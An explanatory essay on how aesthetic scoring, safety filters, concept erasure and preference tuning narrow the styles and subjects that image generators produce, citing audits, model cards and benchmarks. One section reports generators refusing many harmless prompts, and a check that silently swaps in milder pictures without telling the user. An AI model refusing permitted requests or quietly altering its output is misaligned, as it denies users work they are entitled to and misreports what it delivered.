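Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, a volunteer-edited encyclopedia of mainly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, and 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They counted how many scored at least 6 and how many scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images in computer vision research. WikiArt sorts works by both style and subject, so the groups below overlap.

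| WikiArt group | Works | Median score | Reached 6 | Reached 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 2,151 (47%) | 539 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4,898 (38%) | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 4,155 (39%) | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 210 (9%) | 12 |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 33 (2%) | 2 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 7 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0 |

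Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached an aesthetic score of 6.5, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did. Édouard Cortès, a far less influential French painter of city streets, reached it with 208 of 214 works.

Only 177 of the museum's images, or 0.07%, reached 6.5, but that figure is harder to interpret because much of the collection is objects. Among European paintings, 483 of 2,289 images reached 6, compared with only 12 of 37,709 in European sculpture and decorative arts. In Greek and Roman art, 7 of 30,011 did. These low scores may therefore have more to do with the look of catalogue photographs than with the vases and other objects they show.

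Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty, but their data only partly support this. Impressionist paintings, with their loose brushwork and soft outlines, scored as well as realist ones, and 60 of the museum's 177 top images were Japanese woodblock prints, which are flat and stylised. Other developers describe the bias differently. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found that the LAION model strongly favours oil paintings. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found inflated scores for anime and casual snapshots, though it shows only a handful of images to illustrate this.

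A picture's subject seems to explain its score better than its realism does. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of its works that scored 6.5 or higher. A picture with a rough surface can still score well if it shows a recognisable and pleasant scene. Pictures without such a scene score badly. The audit is better evidence about abstraction than about deliberate ugliness, because abstract paintings are not necessarily ugly and the WikiArt categories do not record whether a painter meant to repel anyone.

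### What a cut-off does to a training set

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published subsets at several cut-offs:

| Minimum score | Images left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

A cut-off also changes the mix of styles. In WikiArt, realist works outnumber Abstract Expressionist ones by about 4 to 1. A cut-off of 6 would leave 4,155 realist works and 7 Abstract Expressionist ones, a ratio of almost 600 to 1. A cut-off of 5 would remove slightly more than half of the Abstract Expressionist works, whose median score is 4.96. If nearly all the realist works stayed, the ratio would rise only to about 8 to 1.

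It therefore matters which cut-off a developer used, and when. The model card on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page gives the details for version 1, and Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* page gives them for version 2:

| Version | Training | Minimum aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 431,000 steps from scratch | None |
| 1.2 | 515,000 further steps | 5 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 | About 200,000 further steps each, starting from 1.2 | 5 |
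| 2.0 (base) | 1.4 million steps from scratch | 4.5 |
| 2.1 (base) | 220,000 further steps | 4.5 |

Stable Diffusion 1 trained first on images of every aesthetic score, then spent most of its remaining training on higher-scoring ones. Schuhmann writes that its developers used the subset scoring 5 or more, and *LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) says much the same, but this is true only of the later stages. Version 2.0 trained only on images scoring at least 4.5, though more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would have met that threshold.

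None of these stages used a cut-off of 6 or 6.5, so the audit's starkest figures don't describe Stable Diffusion's pretraining. They apply to the small, high-scoring sets that researchers use for fine-tuning, where the 6.5 subset is popular.

Developers now disclose less about their filtering. Stability AI says only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on a wide variety of data, including filtered public data. *HiDream-I1* (2025) reports discarding images that scored below a threshold on a LAION aesthetic model but does not give the threshold. Its successor, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), still uses an aesthetic score to suppress unappealing images, with the stated aim of keeping realistic, artistic and design-oriented styles. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes thresholds that vary by training stage, to preserve varied content early in pretraining and emphasise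 visual quality later. Stable Diffusion 1 used a similar order, which gives a model some chance to learn a low-scoring style before the filter tightens.

### What an average rating discards

As Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) explain in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, aesthetic scoring systems try to predict the average response of an observer. Suppose that every voter gives one photograph a 6, while a third of voters give another a 9 and the rest give it a 4. The second photograph averages 5.7, so a cut-off of 6 removes it even though a third of voters loved it, and keeps the first, which everyone found acceptable.

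Unusual photographs often divide people. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and vote on each other's work, and kept every vote, an average of 210 per photograph. Among photographs with similar average scores, those that voters agreed on tended to use conventional techniques or subjects, while those that divided voters were more often edgy or open to interpretation. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, and the comments suggested that many voters found it funny and others found it rude.

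Murray and colleagues reached this conclusion by looking through examples, without measuring unconventionality. The conclusion is about disagreement among raters rather than low average scores, since some unconventional photographs scored well. Averaging hides which pictures a minority of raters loved, but it does not push every unusual picture below a cut-off.

Theme had a more direct effect. Contest averages clustered around 5.5, the middle of the scale, but "Despair" averaged 4.79, "Fear" 4.80 and "Pain" 4.82. Murray and colleagues infer that negative themes bias voters towards lower scores. Subdued themes also did badly, including "Bored", "Waiting" and "At Rest", which had the lowest average at 4.75. Weaker entries could also explain part of the gap. Although the gap is only about 0.7 points, a cut-off of 5 would keep an image with a typical contest's average score and remove one with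 the average score for "Despair".

DPChallenge voters knew the theme of each contest, but the LAION predictor receives only the picture. This can raise its scores for deliberately imperfect photographs, because AVA includes 609 pictures from motion-blur contests, 840 from grain contests and 1,479 from soft-focus contests, where voters were looking for those effects. It can also reduce its scores for bleak photographs, because the predictor learns from the lower scores given to "Despair" entries without being given the contest's theme.

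Ma and colleagues, whose HPSv3 is a reward model, dealt with disagreement by removing it. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, and would-be annotators then had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair. Only pairs with a confidence level above 95% went into training. (This is a statistical estimate and not the share of votes. In one published example, eight votes out of nine gave 98%.)

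An earlier version, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), had used average people without training in art. The new procedure used annotators with more expertise and raised average agreement from 59.9% to 76.5%. But someone who regularly preferred the rougher picture when the artists preferred the smoother one would have failed the entrance test. The procedure also dropped pairs that annotators disagreed on, perhaps because one image was beautiful and the other bold. The instructions told annotators not to judge only by how well an image matched its text, so they could choose a prettier picture over one that matched the text more closely.

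These rules applied to 652,000 of the roughly 1.5 million training pairs. The others came from older datasets and from the choices of individual Midjourney users. The selection process alone is not enough to determine how the finished model scores an ugly picture when the prompt asks for one.

### Why developers filter anyway

Much of what a web crawl collects is of little use. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million LAION images by aesthetic score. The lowest-scoring samples were unappealing images with too much text and little colour, while the highest were professional-looking photographs and paintings. The scores generally agreed with human perception. *Self-Distilled StyleGAN* (2022) found that an older type of generator produced significant artifacts when trained on unfiltered internet photos. Most people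 who ask for a picture of a dog also want an attractive one without having to specify it.

This defence is more convincing for loose filters than for strict ones. Ma and colleagues tested the LAION predictor on four sets of image pairs for which human preferences were known. Its scores matched those preferences for 77% of pairs in one set but only 57% to 60% in the other three, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs came mostly from image generators, so the test is weak evidence of how well the predictor recognises real junk, which should be easier. Still, a score that often fails to identify which of two pictures made for the same prompt people prefer is a poor basis for selecting the best 0.03% of the web.

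### Training with and without a filter

Taylor and colleagues scored existing images without training a generator, so their audit cannot show that filtering changes what a model produces. Liang and colleagues came closer by training the same generator, Sana-1.6B, on subsets of different sizes drawn from 110 million images. Each filter they used combined an aesthetic score with limits on watermarks, sharpness, information density and brightness. GenEval and DPG measure how well pictures match their prompts, so higher scores are better. FID measures the distance between a model's pictures and a reference set, so lower scores are better.

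| Share of images kept | Minimum aesthetic score | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 3.0 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | None | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

Removing the worst third of the data helped slightly, but removing 95% clearly harmed the model. The experiment does not show what caused the harm, and repetition alone could account for some of it. Training ran for 150,000 steps of 2,048 images, so the model trained on the smallest subset saw each image about 56 times, while the model trained on all the images saw each about three times. A model trained on a random 5% of the images would have been a useful comparison, but Liang and colleagues did not include one.

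*Alchemist* (2025) controls for dataset size by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion models on two equally large sets of images. It selected one set with its own method and the other for visual complexity and high scores on conventional aesthetic and quality measures. Models fine-tuned on the second set followed prompts less well and made images of lower fidelity. The paper attributes bias in that set's content to overly strict thresholds, and the loss of fidelity to excessive complexity.

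Neither experiment measured the range of styles. Liang and colleagues computed FID scores against MJHQ-30K, a set of polished Midjourney images, so the scores could miss the loss of cruder styles. They also show a few subjects that a model trained on 65% of the data drew poorly, including a pastel portrait of an elderly woman. But the comparison model was trained on the full data and also received the quality scores as an input, so the filter may not be the only cause.

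### Do legitimate styles score low?

The first step of the argument is correct for the LAION predictor. Abstract painting, Pop Art and Cubism are legitimate styles, yet they score well below cityscapes and Impressionist gardens. The claim is less secure for rough or blurred pictures, which can score well when their subject is attractive. For bleak pictures, the evidence comes from the AVA ratings, which are part of the predictor's training data and show a modest effect. None of these studies scored a large set of deliberately ugly images.

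Newer scores need their own tests, because changing the scorer may only replace one taste with another. Ma and colleagues retrained their aesthetic model to reduce its preference for oil paintings, and ERNIE-Image's developers built a scorer from deliberately varied human ratings. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, audited three reward models alongside the LAION predictor. A developer who wants to know which styles a filter will remove can run the scorer on labelled art before training, as Taylor and colleagues did. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a generator.

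## How safety filters remove harmless images along with harmful ones

Safety filters remove pictures based on what they show, such as sex or violence, not how attractive they are. They also remove many harmless pictures, because detectors make mistakes and most images are harmless. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000,000 training images, of which 2% are adult. A detector catches 95% of the adult images and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The developer deletes 19,000 adult images and 29,400 harmless ones, so about 61% of the deleted images are harmless.

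These mistakes matter mainly because they fall unevenly across subjects. Most of the harmless images that a nudity detector flags are pictures of people, such as swimmers, dancers and wrestlers. If 24,000 of the wrongly flagged images come from 200,000 harmless pictures of people, the training set loses 12% of those pictures and only 0.7% of everything else. The loss may be greater for particular poses. If 10,000 of the 24,000 come from 20,000 pictures of people lying down, the training set loses half its examples of that pose.

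### Who disappears from the training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that in 2022 the company removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions it used to train DALL-E 2. It set its detectors to miss as few of these images as possible, even though this caused many false alarms, because teaching a model something later is easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

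To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent content on request. For the prompt "a ceo", however, the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered one generated men almost exclusively. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its detectors may also have been biased. Because the two models differed only in their data, this is stronger evidence that a filter reduces default variety than a comparison of two released models would be.

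OpenAI then gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most heavily. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. With this kind of weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values. But weighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filters removed completely.

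The content of the removed data matters more than the amount. OpenAI also deleted almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates, and human judges slightly preferred a model trained on the remaining images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

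### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It had filtered the training data with a LAION detector that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the cut-off was 0.1. If the detector's estimates were accurate, an image rated 0.15 had an 85% chance of being harmless, yet the filter removed it.

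Users protested, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that "a step back" and "a regression" were among the milder comments on the main user forum. On 7 December, Stability AI released version 2.1. It said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022) that the new dataset had greatly improved buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get similar pictures of people.

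For version 2.1, Stability AI continued training the 2.0 model with a less aggressive filter. According to the model card, training ran for 55,000 more steps at the old cut-off, then 155,000 at 0.98, which removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI reports fewer false positives, better anatomy and hands, and better results in various art styles.

The company knew its own data and had little reason to exaggerate the fault, so its account is credible. But it did not publish a count of the lost pictures or measurements comparing the two versions. Version 2.1 also had more data and more training, either of which could have improved its human figures. The aesthetic cut-off was 4.5 for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference.

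Many users were angry that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist whose name was popular in prompts, no longer had the desired effect. Some assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers for the generator. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned the names of many artists and celebrities, but the new one, trained on LAION's data, had not.

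Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, also attributes the loss of sexual images to data cleaning and the loss of artists' styles to the encoder. The Algorithmic Bridge agrees that the artworks stayed in the training data, but claims that the company removed famous artists' names from the labels. This conflicts with Mostaque's account. In either case, the model stopped responding to certain artists' names, but it may still have been able to produce their styles when users described them in other words.

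### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, it promised in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* that the model would overcome common problems, such as unrealistic hands and faces. Users soon found that it often produced grotesquely distorted bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) shows results from ordinary prompts, such as a person napping in a living room and a woman lying on a beach. One user reported getting one decent image in 20 attempts.

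Some users blamed the removal of sexual images from the training data, but Stability AI did not. Its *License Update* acknowledged "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and with words that were too rare in the training set. It also said that initial tests had found the model much better than the older SDXL in most cases, so a good average result can evidently hide a failure on one kind of picture.

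The two explanations are compatible, since a nudity filter that often flags reclining bodies would make that pose rare. But such photographs may have been scarce to begin with, and there were other filters. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, also describes removing near-duplicates and images with low predicted aesthetic scores. To settle the question, someone would have to train a second model without the nudity filter, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.

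### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Developers can also try to remove a concept after training. Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces, for example, nudity or a particular artist's style. Erasing only the intended concept is difficult because related concepts rely on many of the same parts of the network.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasing one artist, they prompted the model for pictures in the style of similar artists. After erasing one object, such as a cat, they prompted it for objects that look similar, such as a tiger. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, recognised what the prompt had named. A good method would score low on the erased concepts and high on the similar ones.

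| Method | Erased artists | Similar artists | Erased objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% | 15.6% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% | 8.1% | 65.4% |

The more thoroughly a method erased an artist, the more it damaged the model's ability to imitate similar artists. Every method also damaged similar artists' styles more than similar objects, which suggests that styles are harder to separate than objects. For example, one model struggled to imitate Albrecht Altdorfer after Hieronymus Bosch was erased. CLIP is an imperfect measure of style, since it recognised only 69% of the similar artists before any erasure. But human judges also preferred the original model's pictures of related objects,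 although there were only 11 judges, all from the researchers' own institution.

Setting the erasure method to preserve related concepts helped somewhat, but the erased concept then began to reappear. Amara and colleagues conclude that many current methods are not ready for deployment. Their results therefore show a risk of the technique but do not establish that commercial generators have this defect.

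Erasing a concept from a model usually harms only closely related concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found this pattern when it erased a dog breed, the English springer, but two unrelated concepts also suffered, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells). Before the erasure, the model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the other concepts. The experiment covered only objects, but if weakly learned styles are as easily damaged, erasing something unrelated could harm a style that was already rare in the training data.

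Nudity is especially hard to isolate. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), a study of video generators, describes it as so entangled with human structure that it is difficult to suppress without making people in general look worse.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A company that runs its own generator can refuse requests instead of changing the model's weights. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often generators refuse harmless prompts. They used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They then turned a sample of 1,800 into harmful versions and kept 1,785 after checks.

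| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, lowest safety tolerance | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the programmers' interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an added checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3, when used through its API, refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and fewer harmless ones. It refused almost three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT, probably because of stricter policies for the general public. Some of the refusals were mistakes. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones.

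Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that another model often refused, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. *SafeGuider* (2025) tested ordinary picture captions and found that commercial services produced an image for 96.00% to 99.85% of them. GuardT2I, an openly available filter, let through only 27.17% of the captions in one collection and 52.34% in another.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, suggest why the errors concentrate on certain subjects. They trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, using the numbers a generator's text encoder assigns to them. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen before and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms. But it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects, such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports.

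Some safeguards try to delete unsafe meaning from the encoded prompt by removing certain directions from it. Unsafe terms are spread across too many directions for this to work well. Park and colleagues took 210 unsafe terms, 30 from each of seven categories, and found that they occupied the equivalent of about 187 independent directions. Removing so many also distorts harmless terms, especially those from closely related subjects.

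Newer systems still refuse harmless requests, at very different rates:

- In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race. It refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%.
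- *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested requests to edit existing pictures. Gemini blocked 14.0% and GPT 11.5% of harmless edits to safe pictures with risky-looking themes, such as violence. They refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with an unsafe purpose.
- *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

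Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2, the two systems with the largest gap in refusal rates, received the same prompts. A capable generator therefore does not have to refuse often, although a complete comparison would also count the harmful requests that each system accepted.

### Rewritten prompts and blocked pictures

A company can rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains how OpenAI rewrites prompts to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically and specify more diverse people. OpenAI acknowledges that this can change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things.

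Cheng and colleagues reduced refusals by rewriting harmless prompts, but the new prompts kept the original meaning only 66.2% of the time in the sexual content category and 44.0% of the time in the illegal activities category. Replacing a sensitive word with a neutral one damaged the meaning most. The sensitive word may be central to a request for a bleak or disturbing picture.

Filters that check finished images make similar mistakes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three detectors of sexual images on artworks that contain nudity, all of which the researchers considered safe. All three wrongly flagged contemporary works more often than works from WikiArt, partly because the contemporary works were selected from those that had already faced censorship. The detector with the fewest false alarms was more permissive about nudity in general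 and no better at telling art from pornography.

There is less direct evidence on how filters affect harmless images of horror and grief. The closest comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that FLUX1.1 Pro blocked 86.5% of their harmless prompts about violence and 35.0% of those about self-harm. The model relies on checking the finished picture.

Better detectors can reduce the loss of harmless images. An early version of DALL-E 3's check for sexually suggestive pictures caught 88.9% of them in one test and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the others. After OpenAI adjusted the training and cleaned up the data, the check caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%. When the check flags a picture, the system generates a new one and steers it away from whatever triggered the check. The new picture is milder, and the user may not be told that it was changed.

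### The case for strict filters

The strongest reason for these filters is that generated images can harm people who never used the generator. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that the web data used to train Stable Diffusion 1 included child sexual abuse material. Such photographs record crimes against real children, and no gain in versatility could justify training on them.

Most adult images are legal, but generators can combine things they learned separately, so a model that has learned both nudity and children may be able to produce abuse images that were never in its training data. According to The Decoder, Mostaque defended the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 on these grounds: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) A model that can draw nudity can also be used to make sexual images of a real classmate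 or colleague, who has not consented and cannot take the images back once they spread.

For a model with downloadable weights, the training data matters even more, because the company cannot check each request. Some evidence also suggests that data filtering works. On Civitai, a site where people share models and images, *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted at least 179,345 search hits for sexual content tagged with Stable Diffusion 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for Stable Diffusion 2. As *Video Deepfake Abuse* acknowledges, people may also have avoided version 2 for other reasons, in which case the difference exaggerates the effect of version 2's filter.

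Removing pictures of children instead of adult content would also have a drawback. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared models trained with and without filtering, using the same prompts and starting noise. Some of the filtered models drew older or more stylised people, but other comparisons showed no such difference.

Preventing abuse of this kind matters more than keeping some harmless pictures, so it makes sense for a developer to accept many false alarms. But this does not justify every false alarm. Stability AI loosened its filter within weeks and reports that the new one still removed adult content, although it did not publish how much got through. OpenAI corrected much of the imbalance in its data without putting back any violent or sexual images.

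### Where safety ends and taste begins

The safety reason for removing a picture is that it would harm someone, and this applies however good the picture looks. A sexual image of a real person is just as much a violation if it is beautifully lit. Removing a picture only because it is blurred, drab or unpleasant is a matter of taste.

Developers do not always separate safety filtering from aesthetic filtering. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* introduces data filtering as a way to limit "undesirable capabilities", then lists the removal of sexual content and the removal of images with low aesthetic scores under the same heading. Removing sexual content can protect people from abuse, whereas aesthetic filtering may improve the typical picture but has to be justified by quality rather than safety.

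Gore, horror and non-sexual nudity are harder to classify, because they can upset people who did not ask for them. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures in response to innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. Preventing this is a good reason to limit what a model produces by default, but a much weaker reason to refuse an adult who asks for a frightening painting or a photograph of a grieving family. A company may still refuse such requests in a product that children use, but it does not have to remove these styles from the model to do so.

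## How tuning towards preferred images concentrates the output

A base model gives some probability to every kind of picture in its training data, so someone who types "a cat" may get a well-lit portrait, a blurred snapshot or a pet-food catalogue picture. A longer prompt narrows this down. Lee and colleagues, who trained Krea 2 mostly on long captions, found that detailed prompts reliably gave better pictures, but that real users' prompts were often short, conversational and vague. Developers therefore tune the model to fill in what the prompt leaves out with something people like.

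### Meta's 2,000 images

In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) described how Meta took a generator trained on 1.1 billion captioned images and tuned it on a very small set of beautiful ones. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions to 200,000, trained annotators cut those to 20,000, and specialists in photography picked the final 2,000. Under the published guidelines, which cover photorealistic images, annotators were to look for vibrant colours and strong contrast and avoid monochrome images, dim or overexposed light and dull backgrounds, so a deliberately grey or murky photograph had little chance of being chosen.

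Training ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, so the model saw each picture up to 480 times. Dai and colleagues stopped there because longer training would have damaged the model's ability to draw a wide range of things. They then asked people to compare the tuned model with the base model on two sets of prompts, a standard benchmark of 1,600 and a set of 2,100 modelled on real use.

| Question and prompts | Tuned model preferred | Base model preferred | Tie |
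|---|---|---|---|
| More appealing, benchmark prompts | 82.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| More appealing, user-style prompts | 91.2% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Closer to the prompt, benchmark prompts | 36.7% | 21.0% | 42.3% |
| Closer to the prompt, user-style prompts | 47.9% | 18.5% | 33.6% |

Tuning on just 100 images made a large difference. The base model won 24.8% of comparisons for visual appeal against SDXL, a leading open model at the time. It won 60.3% after tuning on 100 images and 67.0% after tuning on 2,000. A model can't learn much about the world from 100 images, so this supports Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that the base model could already make appealing images and only needed steering to make them every time. They describe the purpose of tuning as restricting the output to a high-quality subset.

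The paper also reports no loss of generality. This is well supported for subjects, since the tuned model followed prompts at least as well as before, perhaps because its 2,000 captions were written by hand. It is less well supported for styles. The tuned model's advantage extended to sketches and cartoons, but the people who judged appeal did not see the prompts, so a glossy picture could win even when the prompt had asked for a bleak one. Each comparison also used only one picture per model, so it could not show how varied the model's output is by default.

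Fine-tuning on selected examples works differently from tuning against a reward, and it does not have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models moved the variety of their output towards that of the examples, whether the models had started with too little variety or too much. If the same holds for image models, a developer who wants varied output can use a varied tuning set.

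### What a reward does to the probabilities

In the standard form of reward tuning, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the pictures the tuned model makes. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the base model.

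At the optimum, reward − β × log(new / old) has the same value for every picture. If it did not, moving a little probability from one picture to another would improve the total. Rearranging this gives a well-known formula, which Liu, Li and colleagues derive in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026):

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

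Suppose a reward model scores polished pictures 2 points higher than rough ones on every prompt. Tuning then divides the odds of a rough picture by exp(2/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. The table shows the share of rough pictures for two invented prompts.

| Prompt | Before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a street at night" | 40% | 8% | 1% | 1 in 730 million |
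| "a rough, smeared drawing of a street at night" | 95% | 72% | 26% | 1 in 26 million |

The share of rough pictures never reaches exactly zero, because the exponential is always positive, but at β = 0.1 it is so small that in practice no user would see one. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single picture with the highest reward.

The claim that a model loses styles "even on request" rests on the second row, which assumes that the reward ignores the request. If the reward model instead adds 3 points for delivering the style the prompt names, the rough drawing is 1 point ahead, and at β = 1 its share rises from 95% to 98%. For the open prompt, rough pictures still fall to 8%. A reward that takes proper account of the prompt therefore helps the model keep following prompts, but doesn't preserve variety when the prompt leaves the style open.

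Some rewards that researchers use, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, receive only the picture and so cannot take account of the prompt. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of optimising a reward too far: "diversity collapse", in which the pictures become alike, and "semantic collapse", in which their content becomes unrecognisable.

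The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training can stop short of it or overshoot. Liu and colleagues explain that overshooting happens because, in this kind of training, the model learns only from pictures it has just made. Once it stops making rough ones, neither the reward nor the penalty produces a signal to bring them back. A style that should have remained at a few per cent of the output can therefore disappear.

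### How a winning picture can become rarer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of pictures to make the preferred picture more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the base model. Both pictures can become less likely, as long as the rejected picture's probability falls by a larger proportion. Suppose a base model makes two kinds of picture 10% of the time each, and training cuts the preferred kind to 5% and the rejected kind to 1%. This counts as an improvement under DPO because the preferred kind is now five times as likely as the rejected kind, but 14% of the output has moved to pictures that nobody voted on.

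Lee and colleagues saw this drift with several sets of preference data. It does no harm if both pictures in a pair are worse than what the model normally makes, but that is not always the case. The drift also took their model away from what it had learned in pretraining and eventually caused fine-grained artifacts. In response, they added a second term to the training objective and called this variant STPO.

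Researchers have also seen this effect in language models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell dramatically, including on test data, and identified the similarity of the two answers as an important factor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows theoretically that DPO raises an output's probability only if the output wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply. A charcoal portrait that wins 70% of its comparisons would therefore lose probability if the model's probabilities already implied that it would win 80%.

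Part of the cause is that DPO pushes harder on the rejected picture than on the preferred one, as Sun, Xia and colleagues show in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*. When the preferred picture is twice as likely as in the base model and the rejected one is half as likely, the push on the rejected picture is four times as strong. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) scales this push down so that, to a first approximation, the model does not get worse at the preferred picture. It reports better scores for preference, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt on three generators, but none of those scores measures how varied the pictures are.

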